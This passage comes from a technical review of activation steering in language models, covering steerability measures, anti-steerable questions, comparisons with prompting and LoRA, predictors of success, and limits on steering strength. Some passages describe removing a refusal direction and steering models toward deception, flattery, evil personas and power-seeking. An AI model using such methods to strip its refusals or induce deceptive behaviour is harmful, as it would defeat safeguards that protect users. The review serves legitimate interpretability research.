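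Yao and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in 2024 work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who added an average difference at its full length and, separately, removed its direction from the activations, which does not depend on the length. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. The ambiguity is no reason to doubt either result, but the success of the removal does not show how large an addition is safe.

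### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe can be very accurate and still be a poor steering vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the statistical reason. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, and Σ the covariance matrix within each group. The standard linear probe is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Suppose Δμ is (1, 0), and within each group both numbers have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second number has the same average in both groups, but subtracting 0.8 times its value cancels much of the noise in the first. This makes the probe more accurate, but steering with w would also lower the second number, even though its average doesn't differ between the groups.

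A probe can also rely on directions that later layers do not use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the greatest effect on later computation. The probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with them improved substantially and often worked as well as steering with the simple difference of averages.

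A model can encode a fact in its activations and still output something else. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's top prediction in 2% of cases. When the researchers took the activation for the subject, such as "England", and applied their formula for the relation to it, the true answer came first in 54% of cases.

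Adding a direction may fail to correct a model's errors even when the model uses that direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could detect errors on medical questions, but adding a fixed vector failed to correct them. The probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model was using it. But the researchers estimate that 88% of the difference they had extracted overlapped with computation the task needed, so adding it also disturbed that computation.

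Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that make a model produce the right answer even though one can't read that answer by converting the intermediate activations directly into word scores. In ten such cases, a small neural network trained to find the answer succeeded in only five. This makes sense if the later layers still have to compute the answer. A probe's failure at a layer is therefore weak evidence that steering there will fail.

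## How reliably does adding a concept vector change behaviour?

A trait such as caution comes in degrees, unlike whether a model names the right capital, so tests of trait steering need a score that can show small changes. The usual score comes from questions with two possible answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't.

### The measure and what its average hides

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, subtract one answer's logit from the other's:

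m = logit(matching answer) − logit(non-matching answer)

The logit difference, m, is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer. When m is 0, the model is equally likely to give either answer. When m is 2, the matching answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the other (e² ≈ 7.4). Tan and colleagues compute m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of this line is the steerability. If it is 1, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. Panickssery and colleagues instead used the probability of the matching answer, which, unlike the logit difference, has little room to rise once it is close to 1.

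One can fit the line to the average over a whole dataset or to a single question. The table shows m for five invented questions about the same behaviour.

| Question | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
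| Average | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The average rises by 1 per unit of strength, as intended, but questions 4 and 5 move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. They can occur because the gradient differs from prompt to prompt.

A backward move doesn't always change the answer. At a strength of 1, the model still gives the matching answer to question 4, but by a smaller margin. Someone who counted only matching answers would see them rise from three to four out of five and miss both backward moves.

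### Questions that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets. Most contained questions written by a language model about a single behaviour, such as seeking power, accepting correction or holding a particular political or religious view. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

For every behaviour, some questions had negative steerability, meaning the vector moved the model away from the behaviour, and in several datasets almost half did. Random sampling can't explain this, because the same prompt and vector always produce the same logits. However, the count includes tiny moves in the wrong direction as well as large ones. The researchers also tried other layers on the worst datasets, but the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the results.

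The answer format was part of the cause. The matching answer was A in half of each dataset's questions, which should have cancelled the effect of the letter. But the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The easier letter was B for one dataset about accepting correction and A for one about self-awareness. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes".

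Suppose that one unit of the vector raises m by 1 because of the trait, and also raises the logit of A relative to B by 2. Steerability is then 1 + 2 = 3 where A is the matching answer and 1 − 2 = −1 where B is. If A and B match equally often, the average is still 1, but half of the questions shift away from the matching answer. Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of questions in some datasets, including one dataset about preferring immediate rewards. In many others, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" left most of the variation unexplained.

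Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Steering could work poorly on a dataset because the behaviour itself is hard to steer or because the questions about it are poor.

They also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They built each vector from the original prompts, then added a line to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. This is encouraging, but rank correlation only measures whether the same behaviours remain the easiest to steer, and it would be 1 even if every effect had halved. On average, the effects did shrink, particularly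 in Qwen.

Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the added line had changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. The correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but they point to a practical problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

### Do better examples help?

A badly written set of examples might produce a bad vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. They compared seven prompt types, which differed in whether the answer letter was already in place, whether an instruction came first and whether the prompt included five solved examples. For each prompt type and dataset, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it at a strength of 1 on 500 others.

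All seven types raised m on average, and none clearly beat the rest. The effect of every type varied greatly between questions. About a third of all questions moved in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so in the worst case the vector did no better than chance at moving a given question in the right direction.

Vectors built from the same questions but different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, since two vectors of the same type had a cosine above 0.99 when each came from a few hundred questions. Vectors this different can still work about equally well, as one would expect from Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about non-identifiability. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly, and Braun looks for the cause in the geometry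 of the activations instead.

### From answer letters to free text

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours in ordinary written answers, which people want to steer more often than a model's choice between A and B. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how strongly the text showed the trait. For comparison, they prompted the same model with a simple role description.

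| Type of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth type, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting at writing in capital letters.

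Bas and Novak think this is because steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge. For example, a vector may make the text sound more scientific without including Marie Curie's discoveries. This explanation fits the table, but the ranking is uncertain. When they searched over steering strengths, stock characters and style cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both comparisons, so the evidence is strongest for them.

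A steered text can also score highly for a trait without answering the user's question. For example, it can score highly for neuroticism by describing the model's own anxiety instead. Across all trials, steered texts scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting.

### Which writing styles worked

Part of this damage may come from using the wrong strength or layer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tuned both for each of 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the setting that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or more.

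Even so, some vectors produced hardly any of the trait or made the text incoherent. Failed vectors more often made the text incoherent in Qwen, and more often produced too little of the trait in Llama. Six traits were among the ten best in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Six were among the ten worst in both: rhyme, tweets, screenplays, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences and third-person narration. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

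Subbiah and colleagues point out that the successful traits tend to be habits that models already have and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, whereas the vector is the same at every token. The pattern has exceptions, such as the screenplay trait, which affects the whole text but was not among the successes. Capitals for emphasis did succeed, whereas Bas and Novak had trouble with capital letters. The tasks aren't identical, but the difference in results is a reason not to call a trait unsteerable after testing one layer.

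Subbiah and colleagues derived vectors from short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used them on two practical tasks, writing emails and summarising documents. Many traits became much weaker, particularly in summaries. Addressing the reader as "you" and using headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, one of the worst traits on the original questions, became much stronger in both.

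Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the task, because the researchers used a different judge, with a different scale, for emails and summaries. They had also chosen each strength because it did best on five of the original questions, and a setting chosen this way will usually do slightly worse on new material. Neither point easily explains why some traits improved. The safest conclusion is that a score on one task is a poor guide to the score on another, so anyone who wants to steer summaries should tune and test the vector on summaries.

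### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering has to compete with simply asking the model for the behaviour, and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared these methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. A language model judged each text from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (a), whether it is fluent (b) and whether it follows the user's instruction (c). The final score is the harmonic mean,

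3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a text that is full of the concept and ignores the instruction gets nothing.

Averaged over both model sizes, prompting scored 0.894, while the difference between average activations scored only 0.239. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder directions did no better than simple baselines like these.

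Later work narrowed the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied what a prompt does to activations and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training sets v, w and b so that the steered activations resemble those the prompt would have produced. The method adds nothing at tokens where w·h + b is negative. The table gives scores on the same benchmark, including earlier results that Heyman and Vandeputte list for comparison. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights.

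| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction, one layer | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

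In the larger model, training the vector instead of computing it by averaging raised the score from 0.322 to 0.903, although both methods add one fixed vector at one layer. Most of the shortfall in that model therefore came from the choice of vector, not from addition itself. Training helped less in the smaller model. There, steering had to cover every layer to match prompting, and the best method's higher score came with less relevant answers.

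The other methods have also scored higher since 2025. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used tags on Stack Exchange posts to identify the concept each sparse autoencoder direction represents, and tuned each direction's strength. Several sets of directions then came close to the original LoRA score, though prompting stayed ahead. Their concepts, such as "baseball", were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original set. Fine-tuning has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma 2 2B, slightly ahead of 0.867 for a "shift adapter", a trained form of steering.

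### Broad traits and exact words

The type of target also affects the comparison. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested 72 targets at three levels of detail in personality, sentiment and language. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 9B, on a similar scale that runs from 0 to 4:

| Target | Example | No steering | Average difference | Prompting |
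|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | enthusiasm | 1.19 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| How to express it | a celebratory tone | 1.18 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Exact wording | the word "hooray" | 0.07 | 0.09 | 3.12 |

Adding the average difference worked as well as prompting for broad targets, but had practically no effect on exact wording. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it did slightly worse than a plain prompt on broad targets and again had practically no effect on exact wording. Vectors trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did better on exact wording, scoring 1.92 in Gemma, but still did much worse than prompting. Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain the poor results of 2025, because many concepts from sparse autoencoders are narrow.

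A fair comparison of steering and prompting requires text of equal quality. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama 3.1 8B towards being evil, flattering users and making things up, and adjusted the strength until the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. On trait scores, the average-difference vector then reached 30.2 out of 100 and prompting reached 95.7. Bas and Novak had found steering slightly better than prompting at producing misaligned behaviours in a model of the same family and size, but they used a much simpler prompt and didn't hold coherence equal. Trained vectors with varying strength, added at every layer, reached 96.4, so the low score is again due to the average-difference vector rather than to steering in general.

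Format instructions were harder. The best version of the varying-strength method beat prompting in only one of four models. One vector per instruction type can't specify details such as how many sections to write, and when Heyman and Vandeputte left out instructions that contain such details, the method beat prompting in three models. Combining steering with prompting worked better than either alone. Adding a trained vector at one layer on top of the written instruction raised accuracy from 62–86% to 83–93%, usually with some loss of coherence. Where a prompt is available, steering may be more useful as an addition to it than as a replacement.

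### Model sizes and test formats

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, since steering requires access to the activations. Tan and colleagues also tested a model with 70 billion parameters and found that largely the same behaviours were easy to steer as in the smaller models. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested trained vectors in models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that they tend to work better in larger models. None of these tests included the most capable models of 2026.

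The two-answer questions give exact scores but only measure a preference between two tokens. Free text is closer to real use, but its scores depend on a language model's judgement. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that the judge on Wu and colleagues' benchmark tends to favour longer texts, and Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that clearly matched the target concept but scored zero for it. Such errors matter more when two scores are close, such as 1.120 and 1.075, than when they are far apart, such as 0.322 and 1.075.

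*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) points out that nearly all evaluations also use a single prompt and a single reply. Few test whether a vector keeps its effect over a long conversation, or while a model uses tools to carry out a task.

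## Can one tell in advance which concepts will steer?

How well steering works depends mostly on the behaviour and the examples of it. If the cause of success or failure can be detected in the activations used to build the vector, one can drop hopeless cases before steering the model. Researchers have checked whether the example pairs give similar directions, how far apart the positive and negative activations are, and whether the concept can already be decoded with the model's output layer.

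### Do the pairs agree?

Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference dᵢ and the steering vector v:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, v)

In the first example of contrastive activation addition, the three pairs had cosines of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.71, so the agreement, which is their average, is 0.77. Braun measured agreement at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat for the 36 behaviours from the comparison of prompt types. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable behaviours, some differences were at right angles to v.

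Disagreement also makes the vector shorter, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Since v is the average of the dᵢ,

|v| = (1/n) Σᵢ |dᵢ| cos(dᵢ, v)

If all the differences have the same length, the agreement is the length of v divided by that length. Braun found that the differences were typically about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5, and over four times as long for the least steerable, which corresponds to an agreement below 0.25.

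Steerability is the rise per unit of strength, and one unit adds the whole of v, so a shorter vector gives a smaller push. Agreement would therefore correlate with steerability even if all the vectors worked equally well for their length. But length can't explain why some questions moved the wrong way, because rescaling v changes the size of v·∇s but not its sign. The correlation between agreement and wrong-way movement is therefore better evidence that agreement matters.

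Agreement also affects how many example pairs one needs. For most behaviours, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500, and the more steerable behaviours reached this level with fewer pairs.

However, agreement between pairs is a poor way to compare prompt formats, because the pairs may have something in common other than the trait. In one format, Braun put an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour before each question, and left out the answer letter. Vectors from as few as ten pairs were already close to the final one, but they steered no better. A likely reason is that all the pairs contained the same two instructions, which contributed the same difference every time.

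### Separation along the steering line

Braun's second measure starts by projecting every activation onto the line through the averages of the positive and negative groups. The discriminability index d′ is the distance between the projected averages, m₊ and m₋, relative to the spread around them:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the projected values. If the averages are at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. In that case, an activation's position on the line poorly predicts whether the trait is present, so moving it along the line is less likely to change the answer. Across the 36 behaviours, those with a higher d′ tended to have larger effects and fewer questions where the answer moved the wrong way.

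The measured separation between the groups depends on the choice of line. Braun also projected the activations onto directions that two standard classifiers had chosen to separate the groups. Along these directions, the groups barely overlapped even for behaviours that steered badly. With 4,096 dimensions and only 1,000 activations, a classifier can almost always find a direction that separates the groups. d′ along the direction chosen by one of the classifiers, linear discriminant analysis, did not correlate significantly with d′ along the steering line.

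*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that agreement should predict steering better than separation does. Separation along a line ignores the part of an activation at right angles to that line, and that part can strengthen or suppress the concept.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai compare the average difference, which they call μ, with the variation in every direction:

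SNR = |μ|² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, and the trace, Tr, sums the variances of the coordinates. If μ = (3, 4), then |μ|² = 9 + 16 = 25. The ratio is 1 if the two traces sum to 25 and 0.5 if they sum to 50. The steering vector is the same in both cases, but the examples vary more around their averages in the second.

The researchers tested six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 covered personality and attitudes, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and compute the ratio, and the other half to measure steerability. Each combination of dataset and layer counted as one observation.

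The overall correlation between the ratio and steerability was 0.76, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. Removing average differences between datasets lowered it only to 0.74, as did removing average differences between layers. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability, so the ratio is good enough to rank candidates but may still be wrong about many individual ones.

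Directional agreement did nearly as well as the ratio, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82, and did slightly better by rank correlation in all six models. A more elaborate measure of how easily the two groups can be separated after random projections did worse, and the number of dimensions the differences occupy was a weak predictor.

To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known target direction. Each activation was a sum of the target and 20 to 120 other features, and positive examples contained more of the target on average. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the true direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of active features (−0.33) and was unrelated to how much their directions overlapped. The researchers suggest that the ratio predicts steering because it tracks how well the vector recovers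 the direction of the behaviour.

Statistics alone would lead one to expect much of this. With n independent examples in each group, the random error in the average difference has an expected squared length of

(Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋) / n

In the example with μ = (3, 4), 25 examples per group give an error of 1 or 2, against a signal of 25. The error shrinks relative to the signal as the ratio rises. But the other features in the artificial data had the same distribution in both groups, so they could contaminate μ only by chance. A consistent difference between the groups, such as greater calmness in the honest examples, makes μ longer and can raise the ratio, so a vector with a high ratio may still mix two traits.

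### Why the raw size predicted nothing

Bas and Novak's results seem to contradict all this. Across their 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated (r = −0.045) with the trait score of the steered text. They concluded that easily computed properties of a vector can't predict how well it will steer.

One explanation is that Bas and Novak tested the size of the difference without dividing by the noise. Bhattarai and Alhanai ran the same test on their 26 personality and attitude datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak steered, steerability had a correlation of −0.03 with |μ|² alone and 0.70 with the signal-to-noise ratio.

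This can't be the whole explanation. In the four Qwen and Gemma models, |μ|² alone had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72, and in the smaller Qwen model it beat the ratio. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, its rank correlation was 0.49, so a few extreme values may have hidden a moderate relationship. The studies also differed in other ways:

| | Bas and Novak | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Size of the difference | Size relative to variation |
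| Outcome | Average trait score of the steered text | Rise in logit difference per unit of strength |
| Format | Free text | Multiple choice |
| Layers | Layer 15 | Many layers |

The studies differ most in their outcome measures. A trait the model already shows can score high even if steering adds nothing, whereas steerability measures only the change. Bas and Novak are also unclear about their predictor, which they describe once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. If they used trait scores, their result does not directly bear on the geometry of activations.

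Noise also explains why the raw difference became smaller but steering improved as they added examples for a vegan persona. Random error tends to make the estimated difference longer. If the true difference is μ = (3, 4) and the two groups' covariance traces sum to 50, the expected squared length of the estimate is 25 + 50/n, where n is the number of examples per group. It falls from 35 with 5 examples per group to 26 with 50, as the estimate becomes more accurate.

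### Can the output layer read the concept?

The measures so far use only the activations at the layer where one steers. Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* relates these activations to the model's output using the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation. The output-alignment score, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the right answer then gets the highest logit. Computing it requires no training.

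For comparison, Billa trains a small neural network to correct the activation before the unembedding. Its accuracy, A_mlp, indicates whether the answer is present in a form that the output layer can't yet read. Together, the two scores define three regimes:

| A_mlp | A_lin | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not yet represent the concept | No steering method works there |
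| High | Low | The concept is present but not aligned with the output | The average difference fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | The concept is aligned with the output | The average difference works |

The reasoning is that C(h + v) is roughly C(h) + C(v), where C is the normalisation and unembedding. Steering raises the probability of "Paris" if C(v) gives "Paris" a high score.

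Gemma 2 2B is often in the middle regime. For questions about geography, the trained network found every answer at its best layer, while the logit lens never got more than 28% right. At layer 13, halfway through the model, A_lin was zero for all five of Billa's main tasks and steering had almost no effect. An ordinary linear classifier distinguished the two groups with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering did nothing.

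To compare concepts, Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, groups of equal size and the same kinds of template. He could measure steering for 24 of them. Across five models, the rank correlation between the highest A_lin at any layer and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Some of the results for Gemma 2 2B show both the pattern and its exceptions:

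| Answers | Highest A_lin | Largest rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| loud / quiet | 0.01 | 0.000 |

Steering with "even" and "odd" fails because the vector does not point toward the target token. When Billa passed the vector through the unembedding, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target.

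Much of the correlation comes from concepts with an A_lin near zero, which hardly steer. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, though it stayed above 0.8 in the other three models. Each of these figures comes from only 9 to 14 concepts. Billa recommends giving up on a concept if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer and going ahead if it exceeds 0.1, but the evidence for the first rule is stronger.

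The test did much worse on a mixed set of tasks, which differed in the number of possible answers, the number of examples and the wording of the prompts. The correlation there was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.54). Billa regards the differences between tasks as confounders and therefore trusts the controlled comparison. That is reasonable for testing the theory, but people choosing between steering honesty, caution and a writing style are also comparing a mixed set.

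The regimes also seem unlikely to apply to such traits. In the transformers that Billa tested, A_lin was close to zero for roughly the first three quarters of the layers, yet contrastive activation addition works best around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat. The function vectors that worked where a trained network could not find the answer are another counterexample. The approximation C(h) + C(v) leaves out what the later layers do to the vector. A low A_lin is therefore a good warning that steering will fail for one-word factual answers, but not for steering in general.

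Billa's own test on refusal used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. He measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones, and how strongly steering changed the model's willingness to comply. Across eight layers, the two measures had a correlation of 0.945. This supports using separation to choose a layer for one behaviour, but the test did not cover output alignment.

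### Predictors or causes?

These results are all correlations. Braun points out that agreement, separation and steerability could all be symptoms of one cause, such as a model having a consistent linear representation of the behaviour. Proving this would require shaping a model's representations during training and checking whether steerability follows. His comparison of prompt formats comes closest to an experiment. Adding instructions raised agreement without improving steering, which suggests that raising agreement isn't enough. But he tested all the vectors on prompts in the original format, which may have put vectors made from other formats at a disadvantage.

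*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the common cause is instead how strongly the model already prefers one answer. In Gemma 3 4B, larger gaps between the initial probabilities of the answers produced longer and more consistent difference vectors. When the vectors were set to equal length, much of the difference in steering strength disappeared. The researchers also built a vector to favour correct answers, but it favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong.

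If this holds more widely, a vector can score well on agreement because it strengthens the answer the model would have given anyway. SafetyBench, one of the two question sets in that study, also supplied the seven safety datasets in the signal-to-noise study, where the correlations were among the highest. A simple check is to test the vector separately on questions the unsteered model gets right and questions it gets wrong.

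### Forecasts for free text

Braun used only multiple-choice questions, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. Billa tested output alignment on single tokens, apart from a few demonstrations such as making a model place Big Ben in Paris. No one has tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio or A_lin can predict the quality of a long answer. These forecasts also do not cover unintended changes in other behaviours.

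Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) partly extended directional agreement to free text in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions and recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer. At every layer, they computed the average cosine between the resulting activation differences. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well. Using agreement to guide an automatic search for the best layer and steering strength cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score by 39.8% on average.

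They also measured how much a concept's direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts whose direction changed more had lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. Robertson and colleagues argue that many apparent failures come from testing every concept at the same layer, as Braun did and as Bas and Novak did. But Tan and colleagues had found that, for multiple-choice questions, changing the layer rarely helped the worst datasets.

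*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried to predict how easily each of 89 directions from a sparse autoencoder would change a model's refusal rate. The number of nearby directions had a rank correlation of −0.435 with the outcome, compared with −0.339 for a short trial at the lowest strength.

One can also start steering and stop early if it is going badly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers for 150 concepts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A language model labelled each answer as successful, too weakly steered or too incoherent. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from how steering had changed the activations over the first six tokens. Its average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts that were not in its training data. Unlike the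 other measures, the classifier forecasts the outcome for a particular prompt and strength. Fan and colleagues also found that the range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts, and that for some concepts a small increase in strength changed the answers from too weakly steered to incoherent.

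## How far can a vector be pushed before the model breaks or resists?

A steering vector needs a suitable strength as well as a useful direction. Increasing the strength usually makes the behaviour more likely, along a fairly regular curve. Beyond some point, the behaviour stops following that curve and the text becomes incoherent.

### From log-odds to probability

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this curve in Llama 3.1 8B for five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. For each persona they had 1,000 questions that asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the rest. They varied the steering strength α and also N, the number of solved examples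 in the prompt that showed the persona. One formula described the average results:

log-odds = b + aα + cNᵏ

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona. With two possible answers, this is the logit difference that Tan and colleagues used, so a is the steerability. The exponent k is below 1, which means that each further example adds less than the one before. To get back to a probability, one computes

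p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose that b is −3, a is 2 and the prompt contains no examples.

| Strength | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the middle step raises the probability by 46 percentage points and the other two raise it by 22 each, which gives the curve an S shape. In a model that starts at −7, the first step would only raise the probability from 0.1% to 0.7%. Someone who counted answers would conclude that the vector did nothing, although it adds as much to the log-odds as it does in the table.

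Examples in the prompt move the log-odds in the same way. If c were 1 and k were 0.5, the model would need nine examples to reach even odds without steering, but only one at a steering strength of 1. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a persona, and examples as evidence for it. For strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the correlation was the same for Llama 3.1 70B. But the formula describes averages over many prompts, so it can't show which questions steering shifts in the wrong direction. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

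### Past the end of the curve

According to the formula, a large enough strength makes the persona's answer certain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the S-shaped curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. When Bigelow and colleagues raised the strength as high as 10, the probability of the persona's answer fell back towards 0.5, even with 128 examples in the prompt. "Yes" fits the persona in half of the questions, so one would expect 0.5 if the answer no longer depended on the statement.

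A likely reason is that each layer rescales its input to a standard size. Suppose the steering vector v is (2, 1) and two prompts have activations of (1, 2) and (−1, 2), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding 10v changes the activations to (21, 12) and (19, 12), whose cosine similarity is 0.999. After rescaling they are almost identical, so little of the difference between the prompts remains.

The damage therefore depends on how long the added vector is compared with the activation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports this ratio along with α. For seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general tests by more than a fixed limit. When the chosen settings were tested on new questions, only 37.5% both changed the behaviour and stayed within a limit of 1 percentage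 point. The share was 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5.

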